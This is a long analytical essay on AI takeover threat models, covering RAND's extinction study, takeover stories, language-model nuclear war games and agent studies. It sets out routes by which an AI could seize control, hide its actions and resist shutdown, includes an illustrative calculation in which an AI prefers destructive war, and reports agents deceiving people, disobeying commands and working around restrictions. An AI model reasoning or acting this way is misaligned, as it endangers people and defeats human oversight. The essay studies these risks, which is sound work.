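Carlsmith observes that much of the older literature assumes a superintelligent AI so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over easily and in many ways. The literature's conclusions depend heavily on this assumption, because such an AI has little reason to fear failure and can avoid any method it dislikes. It will take over if it sees even a slight advantage in doing so.

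If AI systems gain power gradually, each will spend some time too weak to be sure a takeover would succeed. If it tried and failed, it could lose everything, and other AI systems might side with humans. Meanwhile, an AI that worked better than people could get rich lawfully, without the danger of a takeover attempt. It would also have a reason to protect property rights, because newer systems would one day be stronger and might otherwise take what it owned. Gradual growth also avoids the sudden shifts in power that undermine deals.

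But compromise might not last. An AI might obey the law only until it was strong enough to break it safely. A group of AI systems could also respect one another's property and divide ours among themselves. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to prevent any single AI from getting far ahead, but only with the help of other powerful AI systems. If those systems joined forces, or each stopped taking instructions, people would be in serious trouble.

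### Coherent enough to win

The main reply to this objection is that developers have good reasons to build planners. An AI that can carry out complicated plans by itself could replace a great deal of human labour, which Tarsney notes would make it enormously valuable. To succeed at long, difficult tasks, it has to keep pursuing a goal, find ways around obstacles and recover from mistakes. Training that rewards success at such tasks will therefore tend to reward these habits, which a takeover would also require. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of his conditions for planning and motivation, and that future agents will come close to meeting all of them by default. He is much less sure that seizing power would be their best option.

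Belrose and Pope's own theory partly supports this reply. They think talk of an AI's goals is just a way of describing patterns in its behaviour, and that an AI will behave much like the examples in its training data. If developers train it on examples of persistent work towards distant goals, it should learn to work that way too. They would presumably add that it would learn the goals its developers chose for those examples. Carlsmith also thinks that people could get a lot of useful work out of AI systems that look only a short way ahead or don't plan coherently. It is less clear whether companies would settle for such systems, since some of the most profitable jobs take years.

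An AI wouldn't have to be a perfect planner to win. People change their minds, contradict themselves and lose track of their plans, yet they have conquered continents and committed genocide. The AI that gave up a thousand-step plan 63% of the time would do much better if it noticed its lapses and resumed where it had stopped. Critics therefore need to show that AI systems will fall too far short of the ideal to win, not just that they will fall short. Whether they will depends on how capable and consistent real systems become.

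### What a poor planner would destroy

The reasons for expecting an AI to spare land and machines also assume that it plans well. Turner and colleagues apply their theorems to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it leaves the robot with fewer options. Wrecking power stations and contaminating land would also leave an AI with fewer options, so by the same reasoning most goals would favour sparing them. If the theorems are weak evidence about whether real systems will seek power, they are also weak evidence about whether those systems will be careful.

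An AI trying to finish a task by tonight has no use for a factory it could run next year. One that wanted only to complete a single calculation might not need the land around its computers. An AI with inconsistent aims might begin with a clean method and then abandon it for something cruder. A clean takeover would probably require more patience and consistency than destruction, so an AI too incoherent to rule the world might still be able to do terrible damage to it.

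Poor planning can be wasteful in ways that serve no goal. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many possible plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect more searching to turn up absurd plans that happen to score well, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than schemes against the hospital. They offer the example as a reason not to fear a cunning AI, but nobody could count on such a system to protect anything its score left out.

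Some departures from the ideal planner make people safer without weakening the case against fallout. An AI with a strong inhibition against killing would have no use for a mass-casualty weapon, even if it cared little about factories. A cautious AI would still want to protect its own power supply. But short horizons, narrow aims and inconsistency weaken both the case that an AI would carefully plan a takeover and the case that it would avoid fallout if it did attack.

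## Scenario studies of whether an AI could cause extinction

An AI that plans badly might still do terrible damage, but killing every human is far harder than wrecking a civilization. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. The study examines only whether an AI could cause human extinction, so we can use it to test claims about what a weapon would do to humanity, but not claims about whether an AI would choose to use one.

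### Trying to disprove a hypothesis

Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people often see as threats to the species. The team began as sceptics, as Vermeer admits, and also doubted that forecasts of the probability of extinction were much use to policymakers.

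The researchers counted only the death of every human being as extinction. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would be by far the worst event in history, but it would leave more than 800,000 alive and so fall well short of extinction by this standard.

The team concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction either. Even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world, Vermeer expects some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, though he calls the result cataclysmic. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

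The team could not exclude extinction by other means, but found that it would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, the researchers called one scenario a potential falsification of their hypothesis, but said it was unclear what AI would contribute to it.

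The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since finding a scenario that the researchers couldn't rule out isn't enough. Examining three scenarios also can't confirm a claim about every possible scenario. The study is more informative about the dangers it examined, and it gives a reason to doubt that a nuclear war would automatically kill everyone.

A commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* was less reassuring about nuclear war in its October 2026 report on global threats to health. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*, writes that the commission identified 17 threats, and that two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could wipe out humanity before 2100. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) adds that both remain unlikely.

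The two conclusions are compatible, because something that probably wouldn't kill everyone still might. The risk of extinction depends largely on how severely smoke would cool the Earth, which scientists still dispute. The RAND researchers also acknowledge that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so humanity could survive a war and die out later. The commission's warning about AI is less relevant to misaligned systems, because it concerns malicious use, in which people direct the AI to do harm.

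### What an AI would need

The RAND team identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without people.

Vermeer writes that an attempt would fail if any of these four were missing. If an AI had an independent 50% chance of acquiring each, it would have only about a 6% chance of acquiring them all, but they aren't independent. A very persuasive AI might talk people into giving it control of more machines, and companies that want to save on labour already have a reason to make machines that need less human help. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Developers are trying to make AI systems more autonomous, and they have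 already observed some that scheme and deceive.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a similar list of abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before doomsday became possible. The list includes long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It also notes that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

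The RAND researchers found extinction implausible in their scenarios unless someone was deliberately seeking it. This is harder to reconcile with the philosophical argument, because Soares and Christiano both think that people could die as a side effect. The views differ because Soares imagines an AI that builds machinery around the sun, while RAND examined dangers that already exist. An AI without the objective RAND considers necessary could still cause extinction much later, once its industry had grown enough to make the Earth uninhabitable.

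For a less powerful AI, the requirement offers some reassurance, because instrumental reasoning rarely makes extinction an objective. Suppose an AI wants people to stop interfering with it. Once it has defeated the governments, armies and companies that could switch it off or build a rival, it gains very little by pursuing the last few thousand survivors, who would be too few to run a chip industry. The AI might worry that their descendants would rebuild one, but it would have a long time to prepare. Instrumental reasoning might therefore lead an AI to kill billions of people but give it little reason to kill everyone.

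That would still be an almost unimaginable disaster. Researchers at RAND disagree about how much weight to put on extinction. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reports on a panel at which Nidhi Kalra and Jonathan Welburn thought that AI did not currently pose an irreversible threat. Kalra pointed to how resilient humans have been over millions of years. Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott thought that AI did threaten humanity's future, and noted that it could also cause catastrophes other than extinction.

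### Taking control first

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory makes a related criticism, arguing that RAND's study considers events in the wrong order. People who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength, and disable enough of their opponents' ability to resist, to make the rest give up. An AI could do the same and, once in control, could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

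The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 7,800 inhabitants. The ratio exaggerates how easily the country fell, because the Dutch army had already been fighting a stronger invader for several days. Germany also lost control of the Netherlands five years later, when other countries defeated it. But a worldwide takeover would leave no other countries to defeat the conqueror, so the example still supports the main point that a conqueror can win while almost everyone is still alive.

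If an AI took control first, most of RAND's requirements would become much easier to meet. The AI would no longer need to hide from the authorities, because it would have replaced them. It would already control the important physical systems, and it could keep people working until machines could replace them. The main requirement left would be the objective of causing extinction.

A commenter on the Observatory's post argued that losing control of AI does not make nuclear weapons any better at wiping out humanity, so the Observatory had unfairly changed the question. RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that might cause extinction, and had not tried to reassure readers about the horrors of nuclear war. The commenter added that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics who rejected RAND's conclusions should name one that would cause extinction.

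The reply was that control does make killing everyone easier, because whoever controls a population can do what they like with it. Past genocides needed no advanced technology. The AI would also have no need to hurry, since people who had lost control would probably never get it back.

The commenter is right about the scope of the study. RAND covered loss of control in a separate report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which urges governments and developers to build stronger safety cultures and make systems secure by design. But Vermeer's article draws a broader lesson than the study's scope allows. It reports that it would be very hard for an AI to wipe out humanity, and the Observatory gives a good reason to think that the difficulty depends on whether the AI tries while people can still stop it.

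The Observatory's argument shows that an AI in control could cause extinction, but not that it would. Going by Christiano's figures, an AI that had already taken control might gain almost nothing by killing the people it ruled. An AI with unlimited time would also have little use for a mass-casualty weapon, whose main advantage over slower methods is speed. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

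Vermeer and the Observatory also disagree about policy. Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, watching for pandemics more closely and investing in AI safety research. The Observatory thinks this amounts to waiting to see what happens, which it calls irresponsible. It points out that the full study treats some ways AI could lead to nuclear weapons being used as serious risks, and it is not much reassured by the researchers' view that a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

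### Survivors and surrender

RAND's study supports the claim that nuclear weapons would not kill everyone. Whether it would be irrational for an AI to use them is a separate question, which depends on what the AI wants and what else it could do.

A nuclear war that left survivors would be a failure for an AI whose only aim was extinction, but if the AI wanted to end human opposition, the number of survivors would matter only so far as they could still resist. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, and Japan announced its surrender within days, with the great majority of its people alive. Their survival did not make the bombings a failure, though historians dispute how much the bombs contributed to the surrender compared with the Soviet Union's entry into the war.

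As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an AI is indifferent to how many people live. It values control of an undamaged world at 100, control of a badly damaged one at 60, continued peace at 30 and defeat at 0. If a destructive war would give it an 80% chance of control, the war is worth 0.8 × 60 = 48, which is better than peace. A clean method with a 40% chance of success is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the AI should choose the war, even though it is wasteful and leaves survivors. If the clean method's chance of success rises above 48%, the AI should choose that instead. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the war would cause extinction. But a weapon that killed everyone would be a terrible choice for an AI that still relied on human workers.

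A nuclear war might also fail to end resistance. Some survivors could still be able to attack data centres, and they would have good reason to. The war might damage the AI's power supply more than their will to fight. RAND's finding that some people would survive doesn't show whether they could keep resisting, because a few thousand scattered survivors would be enough to prevent extinction but probably not enough to threaten an AI.

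RAND's reasons for expecting survivors also weaken the argument that fallout would be wasteful for an AI. If there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, a nuclear war would leave much of the land clean. An AI that wanted land for solar panels or data centres could use those areas and avoid the rest.

### Takeover stories

RAND's researchers looked for obstacles that an AI would have to overcome, while other writers have told stories in which an AI overcomes them. Two of the best-known stories appeared in 2025, and both involve biological weapons.

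*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a forecast in the form of a story with two endings. In one, people slow down AI development and keep control. In the other, the AI takes control, builds a large robot economy, and then kills almost everyone because people are getting in its way. By then it can do without human workers, as Cotra thinks it would have to. *AI 2027* gives a reason for the killing but says little about why the AI chooses the weapon it uses.

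In the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI acts earlier, while it still depends on people. It wants to stop them from building a rival but needs their labour, so it has a reason not to kill them all at once. The rest die later, after machines have replaced them. The need to keep industry going also figures in the argument about waste.

In both stories the AI ends up with working machinery, which suggests that the authors expect an AI to care about keeping it. The stories are weak evidence that a real AI would. Yudkowsky and Soares helped develop the arguments that their story illustrates, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues know those arguments well, so the two stories share assumptions and neither confirms the other.

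Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. If a scenario needs five things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only about a 33% chance. Defenders can reply that an AI might take over in many other ways, and that the chance of at least one of them working could be much higher. That is a fair reply about takeover in general, but it doesn't help predict a particular weapon, because each alternative might involve a different weapon or none.

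Some critics reject AI extinction scenarios altogether. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, as saying that the arguments "just don't really hold water". He thinks they appeal to AI companies because they help with recruiting. That may explain why some companies repeat the arguments, but it doesn't explain why they are made by Yudkowsky and Soares, who want companies to stop building the systems these scenarios describe. The recruiting benefit also doesn't settle whether the arguments are right.

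Yudkowsky and Soares don't present their plot as a prediction. They compare the problem to playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can be confident that you will lose without knowing which moves will beat you. If that is right, being confident that a superintelligent AI would win doesn't let them predict what weapon it would use, or whether it would need one.

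## Experiments with language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can't observe a superintelligent AI choosing a weapon, so they test weaker systems. They put language models in charge of imaginary countries, give them a crisis and a list of options that includes nuclear weapons, and record what the models do. The best-known of these experiments is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by a professor of strategy at King's College London. Its results are more complicated than the claim in news reports that AI uses nuclear weapons 95% of the time. They are also only indirect evidence about a misaligned AI, because the models were pursuing aims that Payne had given them.

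The first two experiments date from 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations for 14 turns. Every model became more aggressive at some point, even in scenarios that began without conflict, and a few of the actions were nuclear. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and human national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues describe the result more cautiously in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), writing that the models could be more aggressive and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

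### Payne's tournament

Payne used Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Flash from Google and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two players led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The games covered seven crises, including a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a threat to overthrow the government.

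On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an action and chose the action it would take, which could be different. Both players moved at the same time. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning in total.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional warfare to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each option a number for scoring but showed the models only the descriptions. The model that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game.

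Payne distinguishes tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes mainly against military forces, from strategic nuclear war, which destroys cities. The percentages below are shares of each model's games, counting both sides when it played itself.

| | Reached the tactical threshold | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
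| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Models behaved very differently even in the same crisis. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance crisis, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played Gemini in that crisis, the game escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns.

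### What the 95% measures

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to threats in its headline, but later quotes Payne saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports only that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games.

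In Payne's paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and at least one side reached the tactical threshold in 95%. There were 21 games, so each figure must mean 20 games. The one game without tactical use was the long alliance crisis between two copies of GPT-5.2.

The figure for tactical use is probably somewhat too high. Payne counts every action above a certain point on his scale, and two of those actions are threats to launch a strategic attack. A player who made such a threat without firing anything would apparently count as having used tactical weapons. Claude once chose one of these threats, reasoning that it meant "staying below actual nuclear use".

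The 95% is also the share of games with at least one nuclear strike. The average game had about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions between the two players. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it reports that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time.

### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 escalated and won more often when games had a deadline. It reached the tactical threshold once in six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Against other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline.

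In the race for minerals, whichever side held more territory after turn 15 would get them all, and GPT-5.2 was behind. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

A deadline can have this effect without changing a model's values. Suppose a player values winning at 100 and losing at 0, and counts using a nuclear weapon as a loss of 30. A strike would give it an 80% chance of winning, so striking is worth 80 − 30 = 50. If the game will go on for many more turns, holding back might be worth 60, because the player could still recover, so it holds back. On the last turn, holding back is worth 0 to a player that is behind, so it strikes, even though it still counts using a nuclear weapon as a loss of 30.

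Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned its restraint from training in which human raters rewarded harmless answers. He thinks this training sets a high threshold for escalation but doesn't rule it out. He admits that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

The deadline may not be the whole explanation either. Payne used different crises for the games with deadlines, and some of the briefings came close to encouraging nuclear use. One warned that the side that hesitated would be annihilated. Another mentioned the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons, then told the players they had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. But GPT-5.2 also reached the tactical threshold in the two milder crises with deadlines. He adds that in early rounds of the first-strike crisis, before he enforced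 the deadline, GPT-5.2 still backed away from escalation.

GPT-5.2's opponents didn't expect it to abandon its restraint. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won. In modeling war, Goldstein emphasizes disagreement about who is stronger, but here the players knew each other's strength fairly well and misjudged what the other was willing to do.

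### Accidents and unused concessions

Three games reached strategic nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it, on the fourth turn of the first-strike crisis. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 reached that level despite choosing a less extreme action.

The difference came from a rule meant to imitate the confusion of real crises. Whenever a player took a nuclear action, even a signal, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. In one case GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one step below strategic war. In the other it had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes, which the rule raised by the full three steps. According to some of the paper's footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose strategic war, but the main text makes clear that it did not.

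Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and they could only make the crisis worse. Only the player who had the accident knew it was one. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did, and they generally mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression.

The models also never made a concession in about 650 decisions, although eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The most accommodating thing any model did was return its forces to where they had been before the crisis, which happened 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming.

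The rules make this less puzzling. A player who took the milder action lost territory, and players read in their briefings that any show of weakness would have consequences, such as allies changing sides. Players also had no option to divide the disputed territory or trade it for something else. In the race for minerals, the winner took everything, so the two sides could not share them even if both wanted to. Fearon's bargaining range depends on such a division being possible. The games therefore don't show that the models would refuse a good deal, because neither side could offer one.

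Nuclear threats were a poor substitute, since the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear action of any kind, including signals. After actions above the tactical threshold, the opponent de-escalated even less often (the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another). If an AI threatened people to get its way, its threats might mostly provoke a response in kind, as these models' threats did.

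### What the models weighed

If AI systems naturally saw nuclear war as wasteful, their reasoning should show some sign of it. Payne quotes the models at length on credibility, reputation and the risk of escalation, but none of the passages he quotes mentions fallout or contaminated land. He quotes only a small part of the 780,000 words, so the subject may come up elsewhere, but evidently not prominently enough to figure in his analysis.

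When GPT-5.2 chose the campaign of tactical strikes, it tried to limit civilian deaths by specifying that the strikes would avoid population centres. Gemini threatened to attack the other side's population centres if the other side did not stop its operations. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an essay about the study, says that the models showed little horror at the prospect of all-out nuclear war, even though they had been reminded how devastating it would be.

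The passages contain almost nothing about damage to what the models were fighting over. GPT-5.2 planned tactical strikes on the disputed territory, and its quoted reasoning doesn't consider what state the land would be in afterwards. The closest thing to an argument about waste is Gemini's prediction that its opponent would not start a strategic war because this would be "economic suicide". Gemini used this argument to conclude that a threat was a bluff. On the next turn GPT-5.2 launched its strikes, the accident rule turned them into a strategic war, and Gemini lost.

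The models' silence about contamination is weak evidence against the argument about waste, because the rules gave the models no reason to worry about it. The scoring accounted for the forces both sides lost in nuclear combat, but contaminated territory apparently counted for as much as clean territory, and civilian deaths did not affect who won. A perfect consequentialist planner that wanted only to win this game would have ignored contamination too. The silence is better evidence about how well the models played their parts, since a real head of government would presumably care what happened to the country.

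### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight models single multiple-choice questions instead of having them play a long game. They asked each question five times. Experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios used in the questions. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers also varied the states and the wording, which brought the total to about 380,000 answers.

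Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, which it did 58% of the time.

These results look far more reassuring than Payne's, but part of the gap comes from what each study counts. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the risk would add up to about 47% over a game with 31 decisions. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent who was also escalating, while Jensen and colleagues' models answered one question and never saw the consequences.

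Jensen and colleagues also tested a version of each scenario that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This wording increased the share of answers involving nuclear threats or use by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. It had no significant effect on the other five models. GPT-5.2 therefore became more willing to escalate under pressure, as it had in Payne's games, but by much less.

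The state the model was advising mattered more. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear policies. The researchers read a small sample of answers closely, and a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The models were partly predicting what a particular government would do, which is different from what they would do themselves.

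The models often gave different answers to the same question, which is the most important result for the argument about planners. All five answers to an escalation question matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An agent with stable aims and the same information should not usually choose a nuclear threat in one run and restraint in another, unless it thinks the two are about equally good. Language models produce text with some randomness, and the experiment used a setting that allows it. Still, the answers don't look like those of a system that reliably compares the options and picks the best.

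Inconsistency does not necessarily make a model safer. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent model on escalation and one of the two most inclined to choose nuclear options. Because a launch can't be taken back, a system that would choose it only occasionally could still be extremely dangerous if it had the power to carry it out. Consistency doesn't guarantee safety either, since Gemini was both the most consistent model and the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

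### Does the game cause the escalation?

Critics of these experiments argue that the results reflect the rules more than the models. One problem is that a game can score an ordinary defeat the same as annihilation. Suppose a real leader values victory at 100, a negotiated defeat at 60 and the destruction of the country at 0. A nuclear attack that leads either to victory or to destruction makes sense only if the chance of victory is above 60%. But in a game where only winning matters, a negotiated defeat is also worth 0, so any chance of victory justifies the attack. Payne's games usually had this structure, and in some of them the models' briefing stated outright that losing meant destruction.

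*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses an even starker game, in which two invented nations compete for a resource and the only one with nuclear weapons wins at once if it launches them. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. If the language and the description of the exercise can change the answer, a war game may not show what a model would do when it believed that lives were at stake, and a refusal in ordinary conversation is a poor guide to what it would do if the decision were described differently.

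Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory think the goal a model is given may matter most. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which models led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models set their own agendas and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave one side extra nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons.

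League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't yet tell whether escalation comes from the models, their training or the game. Their set-up also differed from Payne's in more than one way. They propose several hundred runs of a single scenario with a single model, varying only whether the players have a fixed goal and whether they choose from a menu. They also warn that repetition alone can't reveal a model's bias, because the same bias would affect every run.

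If they are right about goals, ordinary language models might not escalate unless someone gave them a reason to. That offers much less reassurance about a misaligned AI, because the argument about weapons concerns an AI that is determined to get a particular outcome.

The models were also playing characters. Payne's briefing described one leader as cautious and intellectual, and the other as unpredictable, cunning and fond of dramatic gestures. Gemini described its own style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase from the briefing. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own habits in both roles. This suggests that the briefings don't explain everything, and the alliance crisis supports his reply. But the habits may be each model's typical way of imitating a leader, so they don't show what it would do without a role to play.

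League and Dawson found something similar in a set of Napoleonic war games, where the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 no matter how the war was going. A model trained on a lot of text about the Cold War may likewise produce nuclear brinkmanship because stories about that period typically include it.

Other critics doubt that the games have much to do with real wars. An article in AI Frontiers argues that no government would let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. Political leaders don't give up their most important decisions, American law calls for keeping a human involved, and the presidents of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. According to the article, the real danger is that AI will make people more likely to start a nuclear war, by fuelling arms races, spreading confusion and leaving leaders less time to think.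 Payne likewise told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, and that he is concerned about AI systems that advise human strategists.

This is a good reason not to read the games as forecasts of government policy. It is less relevant to a misaligned AI, which might act without any government's permission. Human control of nuclear weapons does make them harder for such an AI to use. Whether it could get around those controls depends on its abilities, and a war game in which the AI starts out as head of state doesn't test this.

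RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by the guest contributor Leo Keay, also says that the King's College results offer limited insight into how real wars escalate. Keay ran his own simulations of more realistic conflicts involving the United States, China and Russia, and gave the model military doctrine and historical cases. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a war, well before their survival was in question. Nuclear use usually stayed limited and rarely produced a clear victory. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players. The agreement is encouraging, but it would be expected if the model had learned from the material he gave it, so it is better evidence about human strategy than about what an AI would want.

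### Agents with a job to do

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed*, come somewhat closer to the case of an AI acting on its own. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models acting as autonomous agents, in situations where being helpful conflicted with being harmless or honest. Some agents took catastrophic actions and then deceived people about them, although nobody had deliberately pushed them to. Models that reasoned better were often more likely to do this. Some agents also disobeyed instructions and direct commands from their superiors.

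The disobedience result bears most directly on misalignment. Payne's experiment couldn't test for disobedience, because his models had nobody above them to disobey. The result shows that an order may not stop an agent absorbed in its task. But the researchers assigned the agents their tasks, and doing an assigned task too zealously is different from having a plan of one's own. The result about reasoning is a warning against assuming that more capable systems will be safer, though it doesn't show that the trend continues in later models.

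### From borrowed goals to an AI's own

An AI pursuing its own goals would differ from all these players in what it stood to lose. Payne's models defended imaginary cities and borders. No outcome of the game could damage the computers they ran on, cut off their electricity or kill the engineers who maintained them. The case against nuclear war rests on those losses, so we can't learn from the games whether an AI would take them seriously.

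In a better test, the damage from a war would also hurt the winner. Researchers could score players on the power stations and factories they still had years after the war, or tell them that they depended on a workforce that fallout could harm. They could also offer a peaceful division of the territory, and a clean way to win that was slower or less certain than war. If models switched to the clean method as the damage from war increased, that would be some evidence that AI systems reason as the argument about waste predicts. The evidence would still come from a game, and a model might choose differently if it believed the damage was real.

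The games are more informative about how well an inhibition against mass killing might hold. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that this kind of restraint can last a long time and then fail when the alternative is certain defeat. That is worrying because a misaligned AI might well face a deadline. If its developers planned to shut it down or retrain it next week, it would be in much the same position as a player losing on the last turn.

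Even then GPT-5.2 stopped short of strategic war and tried to spare civilians. Eight games are too few to rely on, and Payne expected newer versions to replace all three of his models before long. But the result is evidence against the idea of a planner that rules nothing out in advance. These models mostly drew the line between tactical strikes and the destruction of cities, rather than at Schelling's focal point of no nuclear weapons at all. People who expect an AI to share their sense of where to stop could be badly mistaken.

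## How current AI systems treat obstacles

The models in the war games pursued aims that researchers had given them. The argument about weapons applies only to a system that has a stable aim of its own and treats rules and people as obstacles to it. Several laboratory studies have looked for stable aims. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their systems had worked around restrictions on the real internet.

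### Consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models have preferences consistent enough to count as values. They put together 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They repeated questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate how often each model would choose one event over another.

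They then looked for utilities that could explain the choices. They assumed that the utility a model gives an event varies a little each time, with an average *μ* and a variance *σ*². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better such utilities fit a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

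Larger models' preferences fitted a utility function better. They were also less often circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller, who could drive between three cities forever because he always prefers the next one. Fewer than 1% of sets of three events formed a circle in the largest models, compared with about a quarter if a model chose at random. Mazeika and colleagues also report cases in which models valued themselves above people.

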